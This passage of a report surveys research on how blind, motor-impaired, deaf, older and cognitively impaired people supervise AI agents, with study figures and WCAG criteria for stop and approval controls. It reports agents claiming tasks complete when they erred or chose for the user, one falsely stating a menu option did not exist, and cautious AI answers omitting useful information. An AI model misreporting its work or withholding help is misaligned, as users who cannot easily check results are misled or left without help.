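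Two much smaller studies tried agents that act for the user. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, worked with one low-vision technology expert and found browsing with an agent fluid and flexible, despite its limitations. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, had four blind and low-vision people compare an agent with a screen reader alone. Most tasks failed either way, but participants completed 40% with the agent and 25% without it. Tasks took 42 seconds each with the agent and 217 without it. The exact figures mean little with only four people, though a fivefold difference in speed is large.

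### Taking over from an agent without a mouse

A sighted user can take over from a computer-use agent fairly easily, because the agent points and clicks much as she does. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (*A11y-CUA Dataset*, 2026) measured how much this differs from the way blind people work. They recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday Windows tasks, such as putting a frying pan in an online cart or making a chart in Excel. They then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under three conditions.

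| | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with a view magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The agent completed 47 of the 60 tasks under ordinary conditions, but 25 with the keyboard only and 17 with the magnified view, even though it could take twice as many steps under these restrictions. Qwen3-VL, an open model, completed 20% of the tasks under ordinary conditions and none under either restriction.

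The blind and low-vision participants never used the mouse. They averaged 179 key presses per task, and 72% of their keystrokes were Tab or arrow keys, which move the *focus*, the place on the screen that receives the next keystroke. They often waited for the screen reader to finish speaking before continuing, and repeated actions to confirm that they had worked. Switching programs often reset the focus, so they had to find their place again. In a task that required recording a selected part of the screen, all eight sighted participants succeeded by dragging the mouse, but all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because they didn't know the complicated keyboard shortcuts.

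A user who only wants a finished job has no reason to make an agent use the keyboard, but keyboard use could help a blind user who has to step in because the agent is stuck, has picked the wrong product or needs her to sign in. A sighted user can look at the screen and click, but a screen reader starts from the focus, which may be far from where the agent was working. The blind user must first find out which window is active and what has changed. An agent that worked well by keyboard could move the focus as it went, so that her screen reader could follow and she could take over from the same place. She could also learn from the agent's keyboard steps, which would be more useful to her than an instruction like "click the gear at the top right".

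Magnification can hide the agent's work from a low-vision user. At 150%, she sees two thirds of the screen's width and two thirds of its height, or about 44% of its area. If the agent is working in the other 56%, she has to search for it. If her view follows the agent, it may jump around too much to read.

Sonnet 4.5 worked poorly for both users. With the keyboard only, it often lost track of the focus after a dialog box opened and kept sending commands to the wrong program. In all three conditions, it sometimes left out only the last step, such as pressing "Save". The blind and low-vision participants listened for a confirmation such as "Saved" before they considered a task finished.

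The keyboard condition only partly resembles screen reader use. The agent could still see the whole screen, and it had no access to the screen reader's speech or to the accessibility tree. An agent built to use both might do much better. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also recorded people and agents separately, so they inferred the difficulty of handing over from how differently the two worked. They had hardly any evidence from people using magnifiers, since only one participant used one and they left that person out of the detailed analysis.

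### Three weeks with OLLA

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in blind people's everyday computer use. Existing agents were hard to use without sight, so the researchers built OLLA, which adds a screen-reader-friendly layer to an AI model. Users press a keyboard shortcut in any program and give a command in their own words. At each step, OLLA sends the model a screenshot and Windows' description of the controls, then carries out the action the model chooses. It gives audio feedback after each action and when it marks the task as complete.

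Eight blind screen reader users installed OLLA on their own computers and used it for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. GPT-5, the model behind OLLA at the time, completed 52.5% of them, partly completed 34.3% and failed 13.2%. In the partly completed tasks, it completed an average of 68% of the necessary steps.

A partly completed task can cause more trouble than one that fails outright, because the document has changed and the user has to find out how. When someone asked for Arial in size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. A sighted person would probably notice, but a screen reader usually doesn't announce formatting unless the user asks for it, so a blind person may send the document with the text in the wrong size.

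The table gives the main reasons for the 597 commands that GPT-5 didn't complete. One command can count under several reasons.

| What went wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an action that didn't match the screen | Looked for "Protect Document" under the wrong tab | 147 |
| Didn't find a control behind a menu or dialog | Stopped at the visible grid when asked for a 15 by 15 table | 128 |
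| Followed a familiar procedure that didn't apply | Went to the "Review" tab to insert a comment when the button was under "Home" | 102 |
| Dropped part of the request | Inserted a page number but didn't centre it | 89 |
| Stopped too early or didn't stop | Kept creating new sheets in Excel | 76 |
| Chose a default | Made a flat pie chart when asked for a 3D one | 68 |
| Lost track of earlier steps | Couldn't return to the previous sheet | 61 |
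| Failed to coordinate two programs | Copied a chart from Excel but didn't paste it into Word | 44 |

In another case, the agent failed to find Word's custom margins and reported that no such option existed. A sighted user who doubts this can look through the menu, but a blind user may have to listen to many menu items to disprove it, and someone who has never used custom margins has little reason to try.

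The success rate comes from annotators who examined the records afterwards, so it doesn't show how many failures the participants caught. It also covers only the tasks participants were willing to delegate. Some avoided anything involving banking, passwords or personal documents. Others gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures. For example, trouble with advanced formatting in Word led some to avoid similar work in OneNote. If people stop delegating the tasks that fail, the success rate can rise even if the agent doesn't improve.

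In interviews, participants said they wanted limited help from an agent, such as explaining an unfamiliar dialog before they acted or telling them where they were when they got stuck. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." Another wanted the agent to ask before clicking anything important.

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are well out of date, and the same companies' current public models are GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Peng and colleagues described success rates of 30% to 60% as typical of agents in 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 later reached 62.9% on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. The newer models tested in PersonaCUABench scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5 had on OSWorld when given precise instructions, but much lower when the instructions were reworded.

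These figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of progress. The choice of test can matter more than the model. Kodandaram and colleagues reran their participants' commands with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed only 48.5% of them, even though it is newer than the model that completed 78.3% of the A11y-CUA tasks. A current agent would almost certainly complete more of the OLLA commands than GPT-5 did, though nobody has published how many. Its remaining failures would still be hard to notice by ear.

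### How Morae pauses for a choice

Sometimes an agent makes no technical error but makes a choice that the user should have made. Peng and colleagues found many such cases when they had the same four blind and low-vision people use TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent, for a week. The participants typed 638 queries, 576 of which the agent could in principle carry out.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 576 |
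|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 189 | 33% |
| Reported as complete, but the agent had made a mistake | 113 | 20% |
| Reported as complete, but the request had left out needed details | 107 | 19% |
| Reported as complete, but several options had fitted the request | 75 | 13% |
| Not completed | 92 | 16% |

The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but 295 of those reports (61%) were wrong or left out a choice the participant could have made. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others, which a sighted shopper might have noticed. In 95% of such cases discussed in interviews, participants hadn't known they had a choice.

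Peng and colleagues built Morae to catch these moments. It handles a typed request like "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" roughly as follows.

1. *Find out enough to ask.* Morae reads a simplified version of the page's code along with a screenshot, and plans its next actions. It starts with those that will reveal whether the user has a choice, such as searching for the water and sorting by price.
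2. *Look for a choice.* At each step, the model writes questions for itself, such as whether several products share the lowest price, and answers them. If any answer is yes, an indicator called A is set to 1. Otherwise A is 0 and Morae carries on.
3. *Check the details.* A second indicator, I, is 1 if Morae has collected enough information for the user to decide. If A is 1 but I is 0, perhaps because it has the prices but not the flavours, it collects more.
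4. *Pause.* When both indicators are 1, Morae stops and plays a tone.
5. *Build a form.* Morae creates a form with standard controls, such as radio buttons for the flavours or a text box for a date. Headings let a screen reader user jump between the decisions, and the form shows any default values.
6. *Resume.* The user's answers go back to the agent, which continues from where it stopped.

The timing of a pause matters a lot, because an agent that asks its questions at the beginning doesn't yet know about the flavours. The researchers tested this on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded on those tasks if it paused at exactly the right step, and on the rest if it finished without pausing.

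| | Pause needed | No pause needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| Agent that looks for choices only at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Morae was clearly better at stopping for the user to make a choice, but Operator was better at completing tasks that didn't involve an unclear choice. About 40% of Morae's pauses came too early or weren't needed. Morae's small overall lead also depends on the mix of tasks. In the field study, only 182 of the 576 feasible requests (32%) involved an unclear choice. With that mix, the same success rates would put Operator ahead by about 54% to 51%. A user might still prefer Morae, because she can try again if an agent fails to insert page numbers but may never learn that it chose a flavour for her.

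Ten other blind and low-vision people tried nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor with each of three agents. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. All ten preferred Morae, although it was the slowest, at 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI.

The researchers measured the variety of participants' choices as *entropy*, which is zero if everyone ends up with the same option and rises as their choices vary more. Entropy was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. People evidently wanted different things, and an agent that doesn't ask tends to give them all the same option. Greater variety doesn't prove that the choices were better, but participants using Morae also made more choices that matched their stated preferences.

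Pauses may not explain all of Morae's advantage. Morae also played a click when the agent pressed a button, a typing sound when it entered text and another sound when an action succeeded. Operator ran in a remote browser and sent back pictures, so participants couldn't use their own screen readers to check what it had done. They rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator. An accessible view in Operator might have narrowed that gap without extra pauses.

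Unlike Horvitz's ask-or-act rule, Morae also doesn't weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this.

### Blind programmers and coding agents

Code is text, so a screen reader can read a blind programmer the same material a sighted colleague sees, but coding agents have made parts of the job harder to follow. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier research, that screen reader users have difficulty telling whether an AI assistant is still producing its answer and become disoriented when reviewing its output across several windows. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) examines how these programmers adapt to tools that write code from a description, and what they gain from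 them.

The usual ways of supervising a coding agent take more effort with a screen reader. Sighted developers can compare the old and new versions of a file side by side, with colours marking the changes, but screen reader users hear one line at a time and have to remember the old version while listening to the new one. If an approval prompt opens in another part of the window, they have to move to it, listen to the command, answer, and find their way back to the line they were reading. Each prompt therefore takes them more effort than it takes sighted colleagues, which may make automatic approval more tempting. Test results are easier to check by ear, because "2 of 40 tests failed" takes a few seconds to hear.

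Coding agents also let blind people make tools that nobody sells. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) looks at what blind and low-vision people create this way. These tools can be awkward to check. Someone who builds an app to read her oven display can tell whether the app runs, but she needs another source, such as a sighted friend or a second app, to check the temperature reading.

### When the answer takes too long to hear

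*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much effort spoken AI output can demand, though it studied Be My AI, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them but doesn't act for its user. Eleven blind people practised with the app in a laboratory, used it in daily life for ten days and then gave interviews. The researchers analysed 418 of their interactions.

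In a University of Maryland account of the study, Robinson (2026) reports that participants typically asked questions of 10 to 20 words and received answers more than ten times as long. The answer to a 15-word question would therefore exceed 150 words and take about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking pace. Experienced screen reader users often listen faster, but they can't skim a spoken answer as a sighted person skims a page.

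The app began every conversation with a full description of the photo, whatever the user wanted to know. More than half of the participants called this a serious problem, including a woman who only wanted to find her keys. The median conversation took three turns, and one took 21. A man frying sausages photographed the pan about four times to ask whether they were brown yet. He would have preferred to be told, for example, to stir them and wait another five minutes.

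Participants learned to get shorter or more useful answers by stating their purpose. In the laboratory, they practised telling the app that they cared only about finding the soup and didn't want to hear about other items. But the app couldn't save such preferences, so they had to repeat them in the next conversation. They also didn't always want shorter answers. One woman checking bread dough asked separately about its size, surface, air bubbles and flour because she wanted to be certain.

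If an agent takes 60 steps to finish a job and describes each one in 20 words, its trace has 1,200 words, which takes eight minutes to hear at 150 words a minute. A blind user would need a short report that starts with the result and any choices the agent made, and a way to ask about the rest.

### Spoken progress, guidance and pauses

The simplest improvement is to announce what the agent is doing. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page that its developers tested and revised with a blind co-author. The page makes screen reader announcements such as "AI is thinking" and reads each reply aloud as it arrives. The user's messages and the assistant's are headings at different levels, so the user can jump from one reply to the next, and a spoken label identifies who wrote each message. The page also keeps the user's place when new text appears. These features are fairly easy to add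 to an agent, and accessibility standards have rules for announcing status changes.

Announcements help a user follow the work, but she can't tell from them whether it is right. OLLA gave feedback after every action, and nearly half of the commands still didn't succeed. A click sound means the agent pressed something, but it may have been the wrong button. One advantage of sounds over speech is that she can hear them while her screen reader is talking.

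AI can also guide the user instead of acting for her. Chen and colleagues built AskEase as an add-on for NVDA, a free screen reader. When the user is stuck, she presses a shortcut and asks a question. AskEase collects a screenshot with the focused control marked, a description of the screen and a record of what the screen reader has just read aloud, so she doesn't have to explain where she is. It also looks up the program's documentation, then gives keyboard instructions one step at a time, without visual descriptions such as "the blue button on the right".

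Guiding a user through a task avoids much of the problem of supervising an agent. The user does each step herself, so her screen reader announces what happened, and she may be able to do the task alone next time. In a study with 12 screen reader users, people completed more unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual tools and found the work less demanding. Those tools included search engines and AI assistants, so the study doesn't show that guidance works better than an agent that acts for the user. Guidance also can't help someone use a calendar that can't be operated with a keyboard.

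Pauses help when the user has a choice to make, such as a flavour or a flight. They don't help when the agent makes a mistake and reports success, as it did for 113 requests in Morae's field study. In those cases, the user needs a way to check the result. Morae could use a second AI model to inspect the screen after a task, but the user would then be relying on another description that she can't verify by sight.

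All of these studies are small. The largest had 30 participants, and the others each had between one and twelve blind or low-vision participants. OLLA's 1,258 commands came from eight people, so one person's habits could noticeably shift the results. Participants in A11y-CUA had used screen readers for an average of 14 years, and people who lost their sight recently would probably find both the computer and the agent harder to use.

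The remedies can also work together. If the school secretary were blind, her agent could announce when it finished each group of messages, pause before unsubscribing her from anything, and explain how to change a filter she wanted to maintain herself. She could then search the archive for mail from the district with her own screen reader, provided the agent worked in the mail program she already knows rather than in a remote browser that sends her only pictures.

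## Other disabilities, age and language

Someone who can see the whole screen but can move only one finger may notice an agent's mistake immediately but be unable to react in time. Few researchers have tested agents with disabled people who aren't blind, so most of the evidence on other disabilities comes from typing systems, voice assistants and chatbots.

### Stopping an agent with one switch

Some people with severe paralysis operate a computer with a single switch, which they activate by pressing a button, puffing air or blinking. *Autonomic responses to correct outcomes and interaction errors during single-switch scanning* reports that many people with severe physical disabilities can give only one yes-or-no signal of this kind. In *scanning*, the computer highlights the options in turn, and the user activates the switch when it reaches the right one. Row-column scanning saves time by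 highlighting whole rows of a grid first, then the items in the chosen row.

*Dwell* input lets a user click without a switch by holding her gaze or a pointer on an item for a set time. On an approval prompt, someone who rests her eyes on "Allow" while deciding may approve the action by accident.

The table shows how long the secretary's request, "clear out my inbox but keep anything important", would take to enter at measured speeds. *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues, 2022) cites the scanning speeds from earlier research. The other speeds are averages from *AdaptType* (Kong, Pavani and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten people with upper-body motor impairments in virtual reality, so speeds on an ordinary computer may differ.

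| Input | Words per minute | Time for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Row-column scanning | 0.3–2.9 | 3–31 minutes |
| Gaze | 6.5 | 85 seconds |
| Pointing with a hand | 6.8 | 81 seconds |
| Dictation | 33.4 | 17 seconds |

*Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017) reports that a very fast user may reach 7 or 8 words a minute by scanning, but that 1 or less is common. Word prediction often helps. In *Thrivaad*, a system for typing with eye signs, it cut the time to write "Apple" from 43 seconds to 18. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, two men with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, wrote faster when they typed abbreviations that a model expanded into sentences.

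An agent could save these users more effort than it would save anyone else, since one instruction, even if slow to enter, can replace hundreds of selections. But every prompt and clarifying question reduces that saving, especially if the user has to type the answer.

Stopping the agent is harder still. Suppose its window has 40 controls in eight rows of five, the stop button comes last, and the highlight moves once a second. Reaching the button takes 8 + 5 = 13 seconds. If the user picks the seventh row by mistake, she may have to wait while the highlight runs through its columns twice, as it does in Bonaker and colleagues' version, before the rows start again. That takes 7 + 10 + 8 + 5 = 30 seconds. An agent deleting two messages a second would delete 26 messages in the first case and 60 in the second, besides those it deleted before she noticed. Faster scanning shortens the wait but causes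 more wrong selections.

A prompt that expires after 15 seconds would give her only one attempt to answer. If that attempt fails, the agent could take her silence as refusal and drop a task she wanted done, or take it as consent and proceed without her approval. The prompt should stay open until she answers.

A separate stop switch would help more than a better place in the grid. *Development of a new high sensitivity mechanical switch* reports on 20 people with ALS, two of whom became unable to scan after six months, apparently because they could no longer press and release the switch quickly enough. Patients who had an emergency call bell could still use it, because it needs only one press, at any time. An agent's pause control could work the same way. For someone with only one signal, the software could highlight "Pause" at the start of every scan, though this would add a second to every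 other selection.

### When voice is the only control

Nine of Kong and colleagues' ten participants chose dictation as their main way of entering text, but it worked less well for corrections. When participants fixed errors in an existing sentence by voice alone, 15.1% of attempts failed, compared with 2.0% when they used a combination of methods they had chosen. Correcting a sentence is much like changing an agent's instructions partway through a job. One participant with muscular dystrophy and an impaired voice rated voice the worst method.

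Researchers measure speech recognition by *word error rate*: the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Three recent studies tested systems on speech that differs from what most are designed to recognize. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) compared eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with *dysarthria*, in which a neurological condition such as cerebral palsy makes speech hard to control. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) used 11,218 recordings from a much larger collection. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 models on stuttered English and compared the output with what the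 speakers meant to say.

The last column estimates how often all eight words of the secretary's request would come through correctly.

| Speech | System | Word error rate | All eight words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dysarthria | Leading commercial services | 1–2% | 85–92% |
| Dysarthria of mixed severity | Best model without special training | 13.4% | 32% |
| Dysarthria of mixed severity | Model trained on dysarthric speech | 6.6% | 58% |
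| Stuttering | Best of 11 models | 13.9% | 30% |
| Severe dysarthria | Every commercial service | Over 51% | Under 1% |

The estimate treats errors as independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so more requests than estimated would contain no errors, and an agent can often infer the meaning despite a wrong word. But some errors produce a plausible sentence with a different meaning. In Toyin and colleagues' recordings, "you're a bully" became "you're bullied". If a system drops "don't" from "don't delete the district's mail", the agent receives an instruction to delete the mail, with no sign of a mistake.

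Training a model on one person's speech can greatly reduce errors. In the case study *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), training on 1.4 hours of recordings cut the word error rate from 128.4% to 15.8%, and using all the available data cut it to 9.7%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add words that nobody said.) Recording for that long is hard for someone who finds speaking tiring. Telling a model the speaker's diagnosis isn't a substitute for these recordings, since Moure and colleagues found that it made little difference or increased errors.

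Speech recognition has improved less for dysarthric speech than for other speech. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for other speech.

If voice is the only control, an agent that mishears an instruction will probably also mishear the correction and the order to stop. Showing the recognised text before acting would catch many errors, but the user needs a way to reject the text without speaking.

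### Deaf users of voice-first agents

Speech recognition can also fail deaf people who speak. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026), in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to give commands to Amazon's Alexa. Alexa recognized everything that ten of them said, which surprised several participants, including one who had always avoided voice-activated devices. Eight had error rates between 0.6% and 31%. Alexa recognized nothing that the other two said, often not even the *wake word*, which makes the device start listening and has to come before any command, including a command to stop.

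The device also did not respond to its wake word when a synthetic voice said it, so the researchers had to play a recording of a person saying it. People who speak through a text-to-speech device could have the same problem.

Participants also tried a tablet with nine buttons. A language model filled eight of them with suggested commands, and the ninth always meant "stop", though one participant had to ask what it was for. The tablet was the easiest method for 45% of participants, compared with 35% for their own speech and 20% for having a researcher repeat their words to Alexa. But each choice took about two seconds to load, the suggestions moved around, and more than half of the participants responded negatively to touch as an alternative to speech.

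Most participants were very interested in giving commands in sign language. In an earlier study that DeVries and colleagues cite, 23 deaf people gave American Sign Language (ASL) an average usability score of 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.4 for Alexa's touch controls. A hidden person interpreted the signs, so the score is for a system that might work better than a real one.

These assistants set timers and change the colour of lights. A voice-first agent that spends money must also alert the user when something goes wrong, and a spoken warning won't reach someone who can't hear it. Captions and flashing lights would help many deaf users, but two of DeVries and colleagues' participants were deafblind and might need vibration or braille.

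### Prompts in another language

Captions don't fully meet the needs of deaf people whose first language is a sign language. DeVries and colleagues let participants answer a standard questionnaire in ASL because some of its English wording can confuse people who aren't native English speakers. Words like "revoke" or "overwrite" in an approval prompt could confuse the same people, whether they are deaf or hearing. A tool name like "batch_modify" stays in English even when the vendor has translated the buttons around it.

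The agent itself may also work less well in languages other than English. *MAPS* (2025), a set of multilingual tests for agents, cites earlier research in which language models were less accurate in languages such as Swahili or Nepali than in English. The models were also more likely to break their safety rules when the request wasn't in English. *MAPS* attributes this to safety work focused on English, and argues that agents inherit the weakness from the models they use.

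Models' weakness in some languages matters more as vendors let a second model approve actions for the user. If the reviewing model is weaker in Nepali, a Nepali speaker gets less protection and can't see the difference. The research that *MAPS* cites concerns older models and doesn't measure how well people understand safety prompts in a second language. An agent could translate its own prompts, but the user would then rely on the software she is supposed to check.

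### Memory, reading and too many safeguards

People with cognitive or learning disabilities may find it hardest to keep track of a job that takes many steps. If an agent asks about a flight, then a hotel, then a refund policy, the third answer may depend on the first. Someone with a poor memory has to search a long trace for the earlier answer, and this is also hard for people who read slowly. Each prompt could repeat the goal, the choices so far and what will happen if the user says no.

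Features meant to help users can also create barriers. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) studied people with cognitive impairment using generative AI with added safety and accessibility features. Some features helped people stay involved in decisions and understand the system's limits. But almost all participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, also had trouble with the added features. Notices about data and risk were hard to interpret, cautious answers left out useful information, and several features at once were tiring. One participant said, "I think these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers." An agent that adds a warning, a summary and a confirmation to every step could easily have the same effect.

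These participants used AI that answers questions, and there is less evidence about agents. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), 34 adults with and without cognitive impairment discussed storyboards of agents, which a researcher showed one at a time and read aloud. This seems a good way to explain an agent, but the participants didn't have to stop one. Research on intellectual disability is even less directly about agents. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a long-term case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome, and *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026) gives the views of parents, whose wishes may differ from those of their adult children.

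A diagnosis is also a poor predictor of how well someone can direct an AI system. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies of neurodivergent "power users" who build elaborate prompting routines for everyday tasks.

In *supported decision-making*, a person chooses someone they trust to explain the options, talk through the consequences and help them express a choice. The person still makes the decision, even if the supporter would have chosen differently, whereas a guardian may decide for them.

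Suppose an agent asks a man with an intellectual disability whether to cancel his monthly bus pass and buy single tickets. His sister might help him decide by asking how often he plans to travel next month and working out both prices with him, but he gives the agent the answer. The agent can support this by letting him send her the question without letting her answer the agent for him, and by waiting until they have talked. According to *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025), technology has mostly helped people carry out tasks, such as using a cash machine or taking a bus, and has done much less to help them set goals.

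### Older adults

Age alone is a poor guide to who needs help. The 28 participants in Zhan, Zhang and colleagues' *ElderBench* (2026) were aged 59 to 84. Some had used a smartphone for only a year and others for more than ten. The OECD's skills survey can't show how well older people would supervise an agent, because it includes no one over 65.

Zhan and colleagues asked these participants, all in China, what they would want a phone agent to do, and collected 249 requests. Some described a problem instead of an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." The best of nine agents and models completed 49.8% of the tasks. When the researchers reworded 100 requests as short, direct instructions, one agent's successes rose from 37 to 61, and a second model's from 23 to 46.

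The study had no younger participants, so it can't show that older people give worse instructions than younger people. It compared the older people's requests with instructions that researchers had written for another test, and younger people also leave out a lot. Rewording helped even with the requests that were already clear. The agents also had to finish each task from a single instruction, so they couldn't ask what the person meant by a request like "The sound is too low", which would be fine for a human helper.

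Many older adults prefer agents that wait for them to decide, according to research cited in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), and so do many younger adults. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), only 6% of 64 students, mostly in computer science, preferred to delegate fully. The 289 US adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) were often happy for AI to do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision.

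*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. Thirty-two adults of various ages tried all three with empty or placebo containers, and the researchers interviewed 11 older adults.

| Version | Ranked first, out of 32 | Preferred by older interviewees, out of 11 | Average rating for control, out of 5 |
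|---|---|---|---|
| User confirms each record | 12 | 3 | 3.86 |
| Automatic, with undo | 17 | 3 | 4.01 |
| Fully automatic | 3 | 5 | 3.14 |

Full automation was the least popular version overall but the most popular among the older interviewees. Some had poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor, which made repeated confirmation on a small screen hard work. Even those who preferred full automation often wanted to confirm unusual events, such as a possible wrong medicine, a changed prescription or an online payment. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* describes a view of autonomy that fits this choice, in which people can exercise it by delegating to someone who will carry out their decisions.

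The three older adults who preferred to confirm each record mainly feared continuous monitoring and data leaving the house. Those who preferred undo worried about false records, which could matter if a doctor or relative later relied on them. You and Zhou suggest a physical switch that takes the system offline, which a user could check more easily than a privacy setting.

A sample of eleven people is too small to show how common these preferences are, and recording a pill is a much narrower task than managing an inbox. Participants gave their preferences after a single session, so the study doesn't show which controls older people use after months with an agent, or whether they notice its mistakes.

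### Sharing control with a relative or carer

Some of You and Zhou's older interviewees liked the idea of their families checking their medication records. A relative who can see an older person's records may notice a missed dose or a strange payment, but can also use that access to monitor the person.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Lee, Deshields and colleagues, 2025) interviewed ten pairs, each made up of an older adult with cognitive decline and a relative or friend who cared for them. The older adults kept control by giving particular tasks to particular people, and by not telling their adult children about all the care they received. An agent that sent every update to the whole family would take that control away.

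An agent's trace can also reveal far more than a weekly visit. Suppose the secretary's father has early memory loss and uses an agent to pay bills and answer mail. If she can read the trace, she may see whom he writes to, what he buys and which clinic he visits. She needs almost none of this to protect him from a fraudulent invoice. A prototype by You and Zhou gave carers a narrower view, a read-only summary of medication records.

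A father could let his daughter pause any payment above $200 to a new payee without letting her read his mail or approve payments. If she wrongly pauses a payment, he loses some time and may owe a late fee, but if she could approve payments, she could spend his money. The agent should tell him whenever she pauses something or looks at his records, and he should be able to end her access without asking her. He might also choose a friend for money matters and his daughter for health, since the relative who receives the alerts may be the one taking his money.

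Controlling an agent is harder for a person who can no longer follow what it is asking. One possibility is for the agent to learn the person's wishes beforehand. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement between 15 participants and an agent they trained to represent their wishes about future medical care. But those participants could still correct the agent when it was wrong. Once a person can't do that, someone else has to notice when the agent no longer represents them, and will need to see more of the person's life than the person might have chosen to show.

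## Accessibility standards and law

Accessibility standards and laws limit how vendors can design approval prompts and stop buttons. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) cover whether a prompt allows time for a slow answer and whether a stop button has a name that a screen reader can speak. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes the guidelines as testable criteria at three levels (A, AA and AAA). Laws that adopt them usually require levels A and AA. The current version, 2.2, dates from 2023, but many laws still refer to 2.0 or 2.1.

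### The guidelines applied to an agent's controls

| Criterion | What it requires | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard (2.1.1, A) | Every function works from a keyboard | The user can approve, stop and undo without a mouse |
| Timing Adjustable (2.2.1, A) | The user can turn off or lengthen most time limits | A prompt doesn't vanish while she is still reaching for the answer |
| Pause, Stop, Hide (2.2.2, A) | The user can pause, hide or slow content that keeps updating beside other content | She can freeze a scrolling trace and read it |
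| Target Size (2.5.8, AA) | Most targets measure at least 24 by 24 pixels or have enough space around them | "Stop" doesn't sit right against "Close" as a tiny square |
| Name, Role, Value (4.1.2, A) | Assistive technology can read what each control is and what state it is in | The user hears "Stop task, button", not just "button" |
| Status Messages (4.1.3, AA) | A screen reader can announce a change without the user moving to it | She learns that the agent has finished or got stuck |
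| Error Prevention (3.3.4, AA) | The user can reverse, correct or confirm legal, financial and data actions | The agent moves mail to the trash, or asks before deleting it |

A vendor can meet the timing criterion by letting the user set the limit to at least ten times its default. A 15-second prompt would then last 150 seconds, enough for a single-switch user to make five 30-second attempts. The vendor could instead warn her before time runs out and give her 20 seconds to ask for more. This works if any switch press counts, but if she has to reach an "Extend" button, one wrong selection could use up the 20 seconds.

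The "Pause, Stop, Hide" criterion applies to what moves on the screen, not to what the agent is doing. A "Pause" button that froze the on-screen trace while the agent went on deleting mail could satisfy it. That would be worse than having no button, because the user would think she had paused the agent.

The error prevention criterion also fits agents awkwardly. A shop can meet it with a page where customers review an order before paying. If an agent clicks through that page, the shop still conforms even though the customer never reviews the order. In the W3C Technical Architecture Group's discussion record *Accessibility Guidelines Group Charter* (2026), a member asked in April who is responsible for accessibility when AI tools fill things out as well as read the screen, a question the guidelines don't settle.

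### "Task running, press to stop"

Suppose an agent shows a spinning icon with this message while it works. A developer could build it as a plain box that responds to a mouse click:

```html
<div class="spinner" onclick="stopTask()">
  Task running, press to stop
</div>
```

This fails the keyboard, name and role, and status message criteria. A better version separates the message from the control:

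```html
<p role="status" id="task-status"></p>
<button onclick="stopTask()">Stop task</button>
```

The first element starts empty. When the agent begins, the program writes "Task running: archiving old mail" into it, and the screen reader reads the new text aloud. If the program added the element and its text together, some screen readers would not announce the text, because they monitor changes in elements that already exist.

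| What happens | Failing version | Passing version |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Silence | "Task running: archiving old mail" |
| The user presses Tab | The focus skips the message | "Stop task, button" |
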